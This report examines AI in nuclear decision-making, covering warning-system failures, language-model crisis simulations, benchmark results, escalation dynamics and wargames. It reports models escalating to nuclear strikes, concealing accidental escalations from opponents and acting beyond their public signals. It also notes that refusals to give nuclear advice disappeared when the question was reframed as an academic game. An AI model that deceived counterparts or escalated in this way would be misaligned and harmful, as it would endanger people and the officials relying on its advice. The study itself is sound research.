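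A general label doesn't show operators how a system can fail. Patriot had been through years of tests, but its crews needed to know that it could mistake a descending aircraft for a missile. Officers also need to know what a warning system's confidence score measures. If "99 per cent" means that the signal looks like a missile, they still have to allow for how rare attacks are. In 1983, Petrov rightly doubted a warning that the Soviet computer had rated as highly reliable.

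Having software explain its conclusions has mixed results, according to Kahn and colleagues, who draw on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti. Explanations that are too simple or demand too much effort can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An officer with three minutes to assess a launch could easily take a fluent explanation as a reason to stop checking. The review found more support for designs that make people engage critically with a machine's answer and verify it independently.

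Independent checks also have the clearest rationale. In the illustrative calculation, the estimated chance of an attack rose from 1 to 91 per cent when a second sensor agreed with the first, and fell to 0.01 per cent when the second sensor detected nothing. No training course could improve an officer's judgement by as much. The benefit depends on the check being independent of what it is checking, which the missing IFF reply in the Tornado case was not.

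The check also has to be easy to use. The *Vincennes* had the correct altitude on several consoles, and both Crowe and Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider showing it on the large screens. It would also help if someone had the specific duty of checking it. On the *Vincennes*, the captain had moved his best air-defence officer into an advisory seat and left an inexperienced one in the post that should have provided a second opinion. Crist thought this had deprived the ship of a double check on what its operators were reporting.

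A crew that doubts a real warning and takes time to check it may lose its chance to respond. The Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the same delay could have killed the crew if the symbol on their screen had represented a real missile.

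## How do language models behave as decision-makers in simulated nuclear crises?

Unlike a warning system, which reports a possible incoming attack, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can write a memo on what an opponent intends and how a leader could respond. No nuclear state says it would let such a program decide to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of that decision.

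These promises allow AI a large advisory role. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who argued for the American pledge inside the White House, says that AI has to be used throughout nuclear command and that only the decision must stay with the president.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of such advice, in which staff at US European Command give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask it for ways to deter an attack. Suppose it suggests an exercise, reinforcements, a public warning and a nuclear threat. The commander is free to reject all four, but will probably spend the meeting comparing them, using the model's account of Russian intentions. A private call to Moscow may never come up, in which case the commander cannot weigh it. The nuclear threat may also seem more ordinary because it is on the list.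 These problems can arise without automation bias, though it would make them worse.

It is therefore useful to know what models recommend in a nuclear crisis, how stable their recommendations are, and what changes them.

### The first simulations

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, each simulation began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and over 14 simulated days the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. In Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, most models escalated. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use, and the escalation came suddenly and without a reliable pattern.

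Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that the models can be more aggressive. Both report that the models behaved differently when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

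A more recent comparison with people is less alarming. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' choices in four crisis simulations with human results. The models chose much as people did in the first rounds but differed more from them later. They mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk.

### Payne's tournament

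Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne based the two fictional states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and a cautious leader, and the other had a larger army and a risk-taking leader.

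Every turn went through the same steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could be different.
4. The game revealed both actions at once and moved the territorial balance towards the side that had escalated further. A lead of five points won the game.

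The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The options above these rose from diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, through nuclear signals, threats and strikes, to an all-out attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number for scoring, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a first limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for the attack on cities, but showed the models only the descriptions.

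Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was accidental. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the opponent about them, but none did.

Opponents read these accidents as deliberate, which Payne considers a bias that people share. But most nuclear-level actions were deliberate, so a player who assumed that any given one was deliberate would usually have been right. It is more worrying that the side that had the accident didn't tell its opponent, since only that side could have cleared up the misunderstanding.

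Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had signalled about three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's signals were reliable at low levels of escalation, but from the middle of the escalation ladder upwards, most of its actions went further than it had signalled.

### How often the models went nuclear

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level, counting the two sides of a game against itself separately.

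| Highest levels reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear attack | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. The one exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne counts the other games as "tactical nuclear use", meaning the use of smaller weapons against military targets. The 95 per cent figure may overstate actual use, because two of the levels above a limited strike are threats against cities, which a model could make without having fired anything.

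Models chose all-out attacks less often than the last row suggests. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but both times an accident escalated a lower choice, a final warning in one case and several strikes on military targets in the other. The only deliberate all-out attack was Gemini's, on the fourth turn of a game.

Nuclear use also looks more common when measured as a share of games than as a share of moves. Payne lists 28 moves at or above the first-strike level that had a following turn. Even if both players had also reached that level on the last turn of every game, such moves would make up at most about 11 per cent of all moves. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only four of the 28 cases.

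### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won. The win rates in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
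| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Average action without a deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action with a deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |

On average, GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most in games with a deadline. Claude escalated about as much as before, but it lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2 after winning all three without a deadline. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

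Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which developers reward the model for answers that human raters prefer. He thinks this training raises the threshold for escalation without forbidding it, but acknowledges that he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. An agency that tested the model only without deadlines would have seen it reach the level of a nuclear strike in one game out of six, but the model did so in all eight games with deadlines.

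These results come from a small number of games. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, splits as lopsided as GPT-5.2's and Claude's would each occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The two results also overlap, because three of GPT-5.2's wins were Claude's losses.

The deadline games also had different storylines. In one scenario, Payne told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he told them that defeat would destroy their country's independence and that they must consider all options. All three all-out attacks came in these two scenarios, so the wording may have mattered as much as the deadline.

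Prompt wording can't explain everything, though. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in the mineral contest even though the prompt did not mention them. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 held back when the game did not enforce the deadline, but he gives no figures. A better test would run every scenario many times with a deadline and many times without one.

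### Why did no model make a concession?

In more than 650 moves, no model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The models did choose 45 times to return their forces to where they had stood before the crisis. That is a withdrawal of a kind, so Payne's description of the models as refusing ever to accommodate or withdraw is slightly too strong.

The game's rules gave the models little reason to concede. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, so conceding to an opponent who kept escalating meant losing territory. A game could end in a territorial victory, a surrender, mutual destruction or the turn limit, but not in a settlement that left both sides better off. The prompts also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, backing down would make allies defect, and in another it would invite challenges around the world.

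The rules also gave players a reason to want a nuclear weapon used, because a threat to destroy cities counted as a much weaker threat until one side had used one. In Claude's game against itself, one side was nearly four points behind and close to defeat. Two turns later it threatened the other side's cities while its opponent made a lesser nuclear threat, and the difference between the two threats was enough to win the game outright. In a real crisis, a threat like that would not change troop positions or borders unless the other government gave way.

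Payne says these rates of nuclear use are very high by historical standards. But no leader has ever faced this scoring system, and the study had no human players for comparison. People who knew they were in a game and that falling behind meant losing might also have used nuclear weapons often.

Two results suggest that the rules were only part of the cause. GPT-5.2's game against itself ran for 40 turns under the same rules without either side threatening or using nuclear weapons. And no model chose the smallest concession, a symbolic gesture that scored only five points below returning to the start line on a scale that runs to 1,000. Payne offers two explanations, which the tournament cannot distinguish: training makes models able to escalate but not to give in, or models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

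### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI asked models for advice instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers then varied the country receiving the advice and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, with the answer options in a new random order each time.

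In one escalation scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The model, as an adviser, must recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The scenario has no correct answer, so the results show only how the models differ and how consistent they are.

| Model | No escalation | Conventional threat or attack | Nuclear threat | Nuclear attack | Same answer all five times |
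|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 42% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 36% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58% | 29% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 45% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 48% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 50% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 39% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

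The models hardly ever recommended a nuclear attack, but they recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that recommend such threats this readily could help normalise them. How much this matters depends on whether the threats were bad advice, which the benchmark does not measure. Threatening nuclear retaliation after losing half an arsenal is close to normal deterrence.

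For 24 per cent of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did so for 42 per cent. A leader who received a memo from one run could not tell that a second run of the same question might have added or dropped a nuclear threat.

Models that were cautious in a crisis were not always cooperative on arms control. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, yet advised against joining or keeping arms control agreements 69 per cent of the time. Every model recommended against building nuclear weapons in at least 99 per cent of answers. The results on stopping another state's nuclear programme need more caution, because the paper's only worked example labels a military operation as "no intervention" and taking no action as "high intervention". If the scoring contains the same error, some of those figures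 are wrong.

### Who is asking, and how

The country in the prompt made more difference than anything else that Jensen and colleagues changed. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM did so 55 per cent of the time for North Korea. Some of this variation may be justified, since states have different doctrines and Pakistan openly relies on the threat of early nuclear use. A quarter of the answers for China that the researchers checked mentioned the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

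The difference would matter if an American analyst asked a model to predict North Korea's actions by playing its adviser. The analyst would get nuclear options about three times as often as for the United States in matching scenarios. The benchmark cannot show whether this reflects North Korean thinking, which would make it useful, or how English-language writing portrays North Korea, which would lead the analyst to overestimate the danger.

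Added sentences had smaller effects. Stating that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change.

Language can also affect what models recommend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same invented contest over a resource called "oranium", varying only the language. Only the model's own side had nuclear weapons, and a launch would win the game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

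Touchent also found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. In the benchmark, where the prompt described the model as an adviser, Jensen and colleagues counted six refusals in about 380,000 responses. A government should therefore not rely on refusals to keep a model from giving nuclear advice, since an ordinary change of wording can remove them.

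The options offered also affect the models' answers. In the arms control scenarios, the models could only accept or reject an agreement. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The original options had left out the answer the models gave most often. People wrote the options in that experiment, but a leader choosing from options written by a model could be limited in the same way.

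### One model in two experiments

GPT-5.2's results in the two studies look contradictory. It reached the level of a nuclear strike in all of Payne's deadline games, but recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than one in 10,000 of its benchmark answers.

Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions in each game. An average game in the tournament had about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of resulting in nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. At 10 per cent, about 96 per cent would. A benchmark of single questions can therefore make a model look safer than it would be over many turns.

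This can't explain a rate as low as GPT-5.2's, so the settings must matter too. In the tournament, GPT-5.2 faced an opponent that kept attacking, and it could choose small strikes on military targets. The benchmark offered one option for nuclear use, which in the example above was a first strike. Playing a leader whose country will lose on the next turn is also a different task from recommending a policy to someone else. The benchmark is closer to how a government might use a model, though the models in it, unlike a real adviser, could not ask for more information or suggest talking to an ally.

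Neither study describes the newest systems. Before Payne published, Anthropic had already replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the version tested in the benchmark, and newer models have since surpassed all three that he tested. The figures for particular models are therefore best treated as a record of older systems. The finding that deadlines, wording and the options offered can change a model's choices is more likely to hold for newer models, because several studies of different models found similar effects, but each new system would need its own tests.

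### From the model's answer to a person's decision

The models' predictions in the tournament may be more relevant than their moves to a government that only wants advice. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's move 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. Between 6 and 11 per cent of forecasts were too low by 200 points or more, an error that can mean predicting a nuclear signal when the opponent launches a nuclear attack.

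Some of these errors came at critical moments. On the eleventh turn of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. It expected GPT-5.2 to conduct a nuclear test as a show of force, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. Twice, just before an all-out attack, Gemini pointed to GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats. If a model had put the same judgement in a memo to a president, the president would have read that the enemy was probably bluffing, along with several sensible reasons for thinking so.

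None of these experiments tested how people respond to such a memo when nuclear weapons are at stake, a question Jensen and colleagues leave to future research. The aircraft experiments by Horowitz and Kahn come closest, but an aircraft has a correct identification that people can partly check by looking, while a recommendation to threaten nuclear war has no such answer to check. Leaders might also welcome a memo just because it supports what they already wanted to do.

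Researchers could test how a model influences officers' decisions without a real crisis. They could give similar officers the same scenario and randomly vary whether a person or a model drafted the options, whether the options included a nuclear threat, and whether the officers knew that a model had written the memo. Differences in the officers' choices would measure the model's influence, which can't be measured by counting the model's own choices.

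Staff who already use these systems could at least ask each question several times and compare the answers. This would reveal recommendations that change from one attempt to the next, as many of DeepSeek's did. It would help less when a model consistently leans one way. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended a nuclear attack more often than any other model.

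## Does automation slow a nuclear crisis down or speed it up?

In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 mostly held back until the game had a deadline. Real leaders face deadlines too, and automation could give them either more time or less. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) finds logical arguments on both sides but no evidence yet to settle the question, because states have barely begun to use AI in nuclear work.

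### How machines could buy time

New weapons are shortening the time between a warning and a decision. Hypersonic gliders fly lower than ballistic missiles and can change course, so ground radars detect them later and officers have more trouble predicting where they will land. Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021) suggests that AI that worked well could give leaders more accurate information faster. Horowitz adds that a few extra minutes could change how leaders think. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguishes quick, intuitive judgement from slower, deliberate reasoning. People under time pressure rely more on intuitive judgement.

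Better information could also calm a crisis even if it gave leaders no more time, because a leader who fears missing an attack may be tempted to strike first. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that an attack is under way, but the warning system has detected nothing. The lack of a warning should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent if the system detects 80 per cent of attacks, and to about 0.1 per cent if it detects 99 per cent. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) makes the related argument that AI could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. But neither argument resolves Agahi's doubt about whether AI can tell a threatening launch from a harmless one.

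A tool also saves time only if officers rely on it. Horowitz expects militaries to trust new AI too much at first, then enter a "trust gap" in which they trust it less than they should. During a trust gap, officers might repeat all of the software's work by hand and save no time. If they trusted it too much, they could save minutes by skipping the checks that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The safest way to save time would be to speed up those checks, for example by showing the raw satellite and radar data side by side.

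### Who gets the three minutes?

In Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, the president's briefing starts at minute 9. Suppose new software brings that forward to minute 6 by speeding up the assessment and the calls. The table gives the length of each step in minutes and shows how the result depends on what the command does with the time:

| Use of the saved time | Warning and calls | Briefing | President deliberates | Order and launch | Last silo missile leaves |
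|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new software | 9 | 1 | 7 | 10 | Minute 27 |
| The president gets it | 6 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Minute 27 |
| Warning officers make more checks | 9 | 1 | 7 | 10 | Minute 27 |
| The briefing covers more options | 6 | 4 | 7 | 10 | Minute 27 |
| The command launches earlier, to be safe | 6 | 1 | 7 | 10 | Minute 24 |
| The rival's missiles now arrive three minutes sooner | 6 | 1 | 7 | 10 | Minute 24 |

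With the new software, the president has longer to deliberate in only one of the five cases. Extra checks by the warning officers might be just as valuable, since a president with ten minutes and a bad warning could still make a terrible decision. But if the command used the saved time to launch earlier, the software would not help prevent a mistake.

Even if the president got all three minutes, they would come before radar, the second sensor, could confirm the warning. Deliberation would begin at minute 7, but the radars detect missiles only about ten minutes into flight. Software can't change this, because a missile has to rise above the horizon before a ground radar can detect it. The president could use the time to reach another adviser or call Moscow, but a president who decided quickly might order a launch earlier than before, with less evidence. A command could guard against this by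 requiring the radar report before anyone asks the president for a decision.

Three extra minutes would matter most if a submarine near the US coast attacked, because the president might otherwise have no time to deliberate.

American commands have used extra time both to check warnings and to keep the option of a fast launch. After the false alarms of June 1980, Strategic Air Command chose to take time for an extra check before alerting its bomber crews. The infrared satellites of 1970 are a less encouraging precedent. They detect a launch about nine minutes before the radars do, and this extra warning made it easier for the United States to keep the launch-under-attack procedures it already had. Without the satellites, every step in Blair's timeline would come nine minutes later, and the last silo missiles would leave at minute 29 even if the president gave the order straight after the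 briefing.

### How the time could disappear

If automation gives a state more time to decide, a rival can cancel out that gain by speeding up its own forces. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that as fast weapons spread, a state will find it harder to protect itself without also becoming better at striking first. Its rival's weapons then become less likely to survive an attack, which gives the rival a reason to shorten its own procedures.

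Conventional war could have the same effect. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, spoke of forces operating at "machine speed". Horowitz describes the fear that a country could lose a conventional war, or that it could lose its leaders, before it had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. A government that feared this might adopt launch on warning or delegate authority to its commanders in advance.

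Even an early prediction of an attack can leave a leader less time to decide. Suppose software studies crew movements and radio traffic and estimates a 70 per cent chance of a missile launch within two hours. The missile can only be destroyed on the ground before it launches, so advisers could start pressing for an attack while there is still no missile in the air for any sensor to confirm. If the forecast is well calibrated, a leader who acts on it has a 30 per cent chance of attacking an opponent who was not about to launch.

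Horowitz thinks many of these fears assume that states will behave unwisely. Militaries want reliable weapons, test them strictly and dislike giving up control. Leaders try to avoid limiting their own options, and war plans already account for the possibility of a quick conventional defeat.

These are good reasons to doubt that many governments will let software decide whether to launch. They are less reassuring about whether a command will keep the minutes that automation saves, because it could lose them without doing anything reckless, through a longer briefing or an earlier launch that looked prudent to the planners who proposed it.

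### When both sides automate

The time budget treats the attacker's behaviour as fixed, but in a crisis each side reacts to the other. Suppose one country's software reports that its rival's mobile missiles have left their garrisons, and recommends moving bombers to remote airfields to protect them. The rival's software detects the bombers moving and recommends sending out more missiles. Both recommendations are defensive, but each looks to the other side like preparation for war.

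In a simple model of when this grows out of control, each side answers the other's latest step with one *k* times as large. If the first step has size 1, the steps add up to 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on.

- If *k* is 0.5, the steps shrink and add up to 2.
- If *k* is 0.9, they still shrink, but they add up to 10.
- If *k* is 1.1, they keep growing, and after ten responses the latest step is about 2.6 times the size of the first.

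The speed of responses determines how long people have to notice the pattern and stop it, but it doesn't change the total the responses add up to. Ten responses take two and a half days if staff officers need six hours for each, but only 50 minutes if software and remotely controlled forces respond in five minutes. Two fast systems with mild responses could therefore be safer than two slow ones that always respond with a larger action than the last.

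People can also decide not to respond, as American officers in Europe did during the Able Archer exercise in 1983. Software designed to match an opponent's alert level would have responded automatically.

Automated analysis could also treat a rival's reaction to one's own moves as independent evidence of a planned attack. Suppose a rival would disperse its missiles before 90 per cent of planned attacks, but in only 5 per cent of ordinary weeks. Dispersal is then 18 times as likely if an attack is coming, and should raise the estimated chance of attack from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. But if the first country has just moved its own bombers, the rival might disperse its missiles 60 per cent of the time with no attack planned, and the estimate should rise only to about 1.5 per cent. A program without data on its own side's movements would still produce the 15 per cent estimate, which is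 about ten times too high. This could realistically happen because armed forces keep some of their movements secret even from their own analysts.

### Reading an act that a machine may have chosen

A threat deters only if the opponent understands it and believes that backing down will bring safety. Governments communicate much of this through what their forces do. Moving an aircraft carrier towards a coast can be a warning because the other side assumes that someone senior decided to send it.

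That assumption becomes weaker if software may have made the choice. Suppose an uncrewed ship enters disputed waters. A leader may have ordered it there, or approved a general rule that led the software to choose that route. The navigation may have failed, or someone may have fed the ship false data. These possibilities call for different responses, but the ship looks the same in all of them. As Horowitz notes, outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that using increasingly autonomous vessels to deceive an opponent could be destabilising in a heavily militarised area such as the South China Sea.

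Uncertainty about who chose an act could sometimes help. A government that thinks a collision was a software fault may decide not to retaliate, and the other side can use the same explanation to back down without embarrassment. But a state that caused the collision deliberately could also blame its software, and Horowitz thinks it is especially hard to prove to an opponent that an incident involving software was an accident. He suggests an agreement under which states would share information about autonomous systems and notify one another of accidents. He models it on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he credits with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. He expects the new agreement to work best in peacetime.

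Even without automation, people misread one another's intentions. In 1995, Russian officers took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile. Autonomy adds another possible explanation for an adversary's actions, and a crisis may leave little time to weigh the possibilities.

### RAND's wargame

RAND, a US research organisation, explored some of these problems in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong describes the game's scenario as a future in which China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems, and the players could choose how much autonomy to give them.

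The sides combined people and machines in nearly opposite ways, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation that has published an account of the moves. Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines in the front line. China left more decisions to AI, but had more people aboard its ships and submarines because it had modernised them less. The game went as follows:

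1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, with little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
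3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in it, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down uncrewed aircraft, and the allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew.
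6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

The submarine's crew were the first people to die in the game, and Wong recalls, "It was a different game after that." The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. It also judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because losing a drone gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. The most dangerous combination was machines making the decisions and people crewing the ships. The drawback of having people decide and machines fight was that the allies kept reacting to China and let it decide when to escalate.

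The sequence of moves supports the conclusions about misunderstanding and risk better than the one about speed. The blockade, the submarine campaign and the hunt for the submarines did not depend on anyone reacting within seconds. Misunderstanding played a clearer part, because the Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant. So did the belief that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, since the allies responded by killing people when China destroyed machines.

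In the game, the allies kept people in charge of their decisions but were still the first to kill anyone, although they might have waited longer than a machine would have. Players also tried to show resolve by changing their systems' autonomy settings, but China did not respond to the autonomous missile defences, which suggests that this kind of signal may be easy to miss or ignore.

One game cannot show how often any of this would happen. Other players might have chosen differently, and the game was not repeated without AI for comparison. RAND called the work exploratory and limited it to conventional conflict, so it did not directly test whether leaders would use nuclear weapons. In a real war, the same sequence of events could still involve nuclear forces. Forces hunting ordinary submarines might find one carrying nuclear missiles, and its government could mistake the hunt for an attempt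 to destroy its nuclear forces.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, reports a larger set of games that did include nuclear weapons. The games involved 580 players and tested how cyberattacks on nuclear command affect the risk of escalation. The riskiest behaviour came from teams that had a way into the other side's command system and were overconfident about it, not from teams that feared their own was vulnerable. Overconfidence led these teams to put nuclear forces on alert and attack the opponent's weapons aggressively. Some players also responded to their own vulnerability by delegating launch authority or relying on automation, and their confidence in these fixes raised the danger of unintended nuclear use. If the result carries over to AI, better information might reduce a leader's fear of being attacked while making a first strike look more likely to succeed.

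James Johnson's *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* uses fictional scenarios in which AI-enabled weapons turn a small US-Chinese conflict in the Taiwan Strait into an unintended nuclear exchange. The scenarios help identify steps that planners should worry about, but they can't show how likely such an exchange is, because Johnson chose every step.

### Is the 2010 flash crash a fair comparison?

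People who worry about a "flash war" often point to the US stock market on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by about 600 points in five minutes, then regained most of the loss in the next 20. US regulators reported later that year that one firm had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

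The comparison with the 2010 flash crash is partly fair. Trading programs that each followed a simple rule produced a result that none of their owners wanted, before most people understood what was happening. The same could happen between two armed forces whose systems respond to each other automatically. This is most plausible in cyber defence, where a defender who waits for a person's approval may lose before it arrives. Prosecutors later accused a London trader of contributing to the crash with large orders that he meant to cancel, and a military opponent might similarly deceive a warning system with false signals.

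The comparison with a flash crash doesn't fit the decision to launch nuclear weapons well. Trading programs could complete their sales without human approval, while a US nuclear strike still needs an order from the president and crews to carry it out. That makes an exchange of nuclear strikes within seconds very unlikely under present procedures. Rapid automated escalation between conventional or cyber forces could still leave a president with a much worse crisis and only a few minutes to understand it.

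The market also had protections that a war would lack. The futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, which was long enough for prices to steady. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators could reconstruct events from the records of everyone involved. Two hostile states have no authority that can stop them both, neither can inspect the other's records during a crisis, and no one can undo a missile strike. The market recovered the same afternoon, so in these respects the flash crash makes the danger look smaller than it is.

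### When the extra time would be real

Faster warning is most likely to give leaders time to think if their country does not have to fire before the incoming missiles land. A president who was confident that enough submarines would survive, along with someone authorized to order them to fire, could wait to see whether any warheads exploded. If faster warning saved three minutes, officers could use them to move the president to safety or get command aircraft into the air. Both steps are easy to reverse after a false alarm.

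Horowitz similarly expects states to take fewer risks with AI in general the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. He thinks this may explain why American officials are cautious and why Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. He also thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation. The secrecy around nuclear command will make his prediction hard to test.

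AI could also damage a government's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Drones and satellites might follow mobile launchers, and sensors in narrow sea passages might detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. Horowitz doubts that this will soon be enough for a successful first strike. A launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could travel nearly 17 kilometres in the 20 minutes after a drone saw it, so an attacker would have to track every launcher continuously and send the positions to weapons already in flight. Underwater vehicles have little power and struggle to communicate, and monitoring submarines would take a very large number of them. Even so, a government that mistakenly feared losing its submarines could prepare to launch its weapons faster.

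The states that would benefit most from a few extra minutes therefore also have the most reason to use them to launch sooner. The United States is better placed because it can already wait to launch its submarines' missiles. But as long as it keeps the option of launch under attack, its president will have more time to think only if launch procedures reserve the saved minutes for deliberation and officers follow those procedures in exercises.

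## Is a nuclear threat more credible when a machine would carry it out?

A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might automate its launch procedures to make sure it would still retaliate. It might also do so to change what an opponent expects. Governments doubt many nuclear threats because they doubt the leader making them would carry them out. If a machine launched according to fixed rules, the leader's reluctance would no longer matter.

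### Threats that no leader would want to carry out

A government's threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities is fairly easy to believe, but a threat to retaliate on behalf of an ally is less so. French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". A government that threatens nuclear war in order to take territory is even less believable, because it would be risking its own destruction for something it doesn't need.

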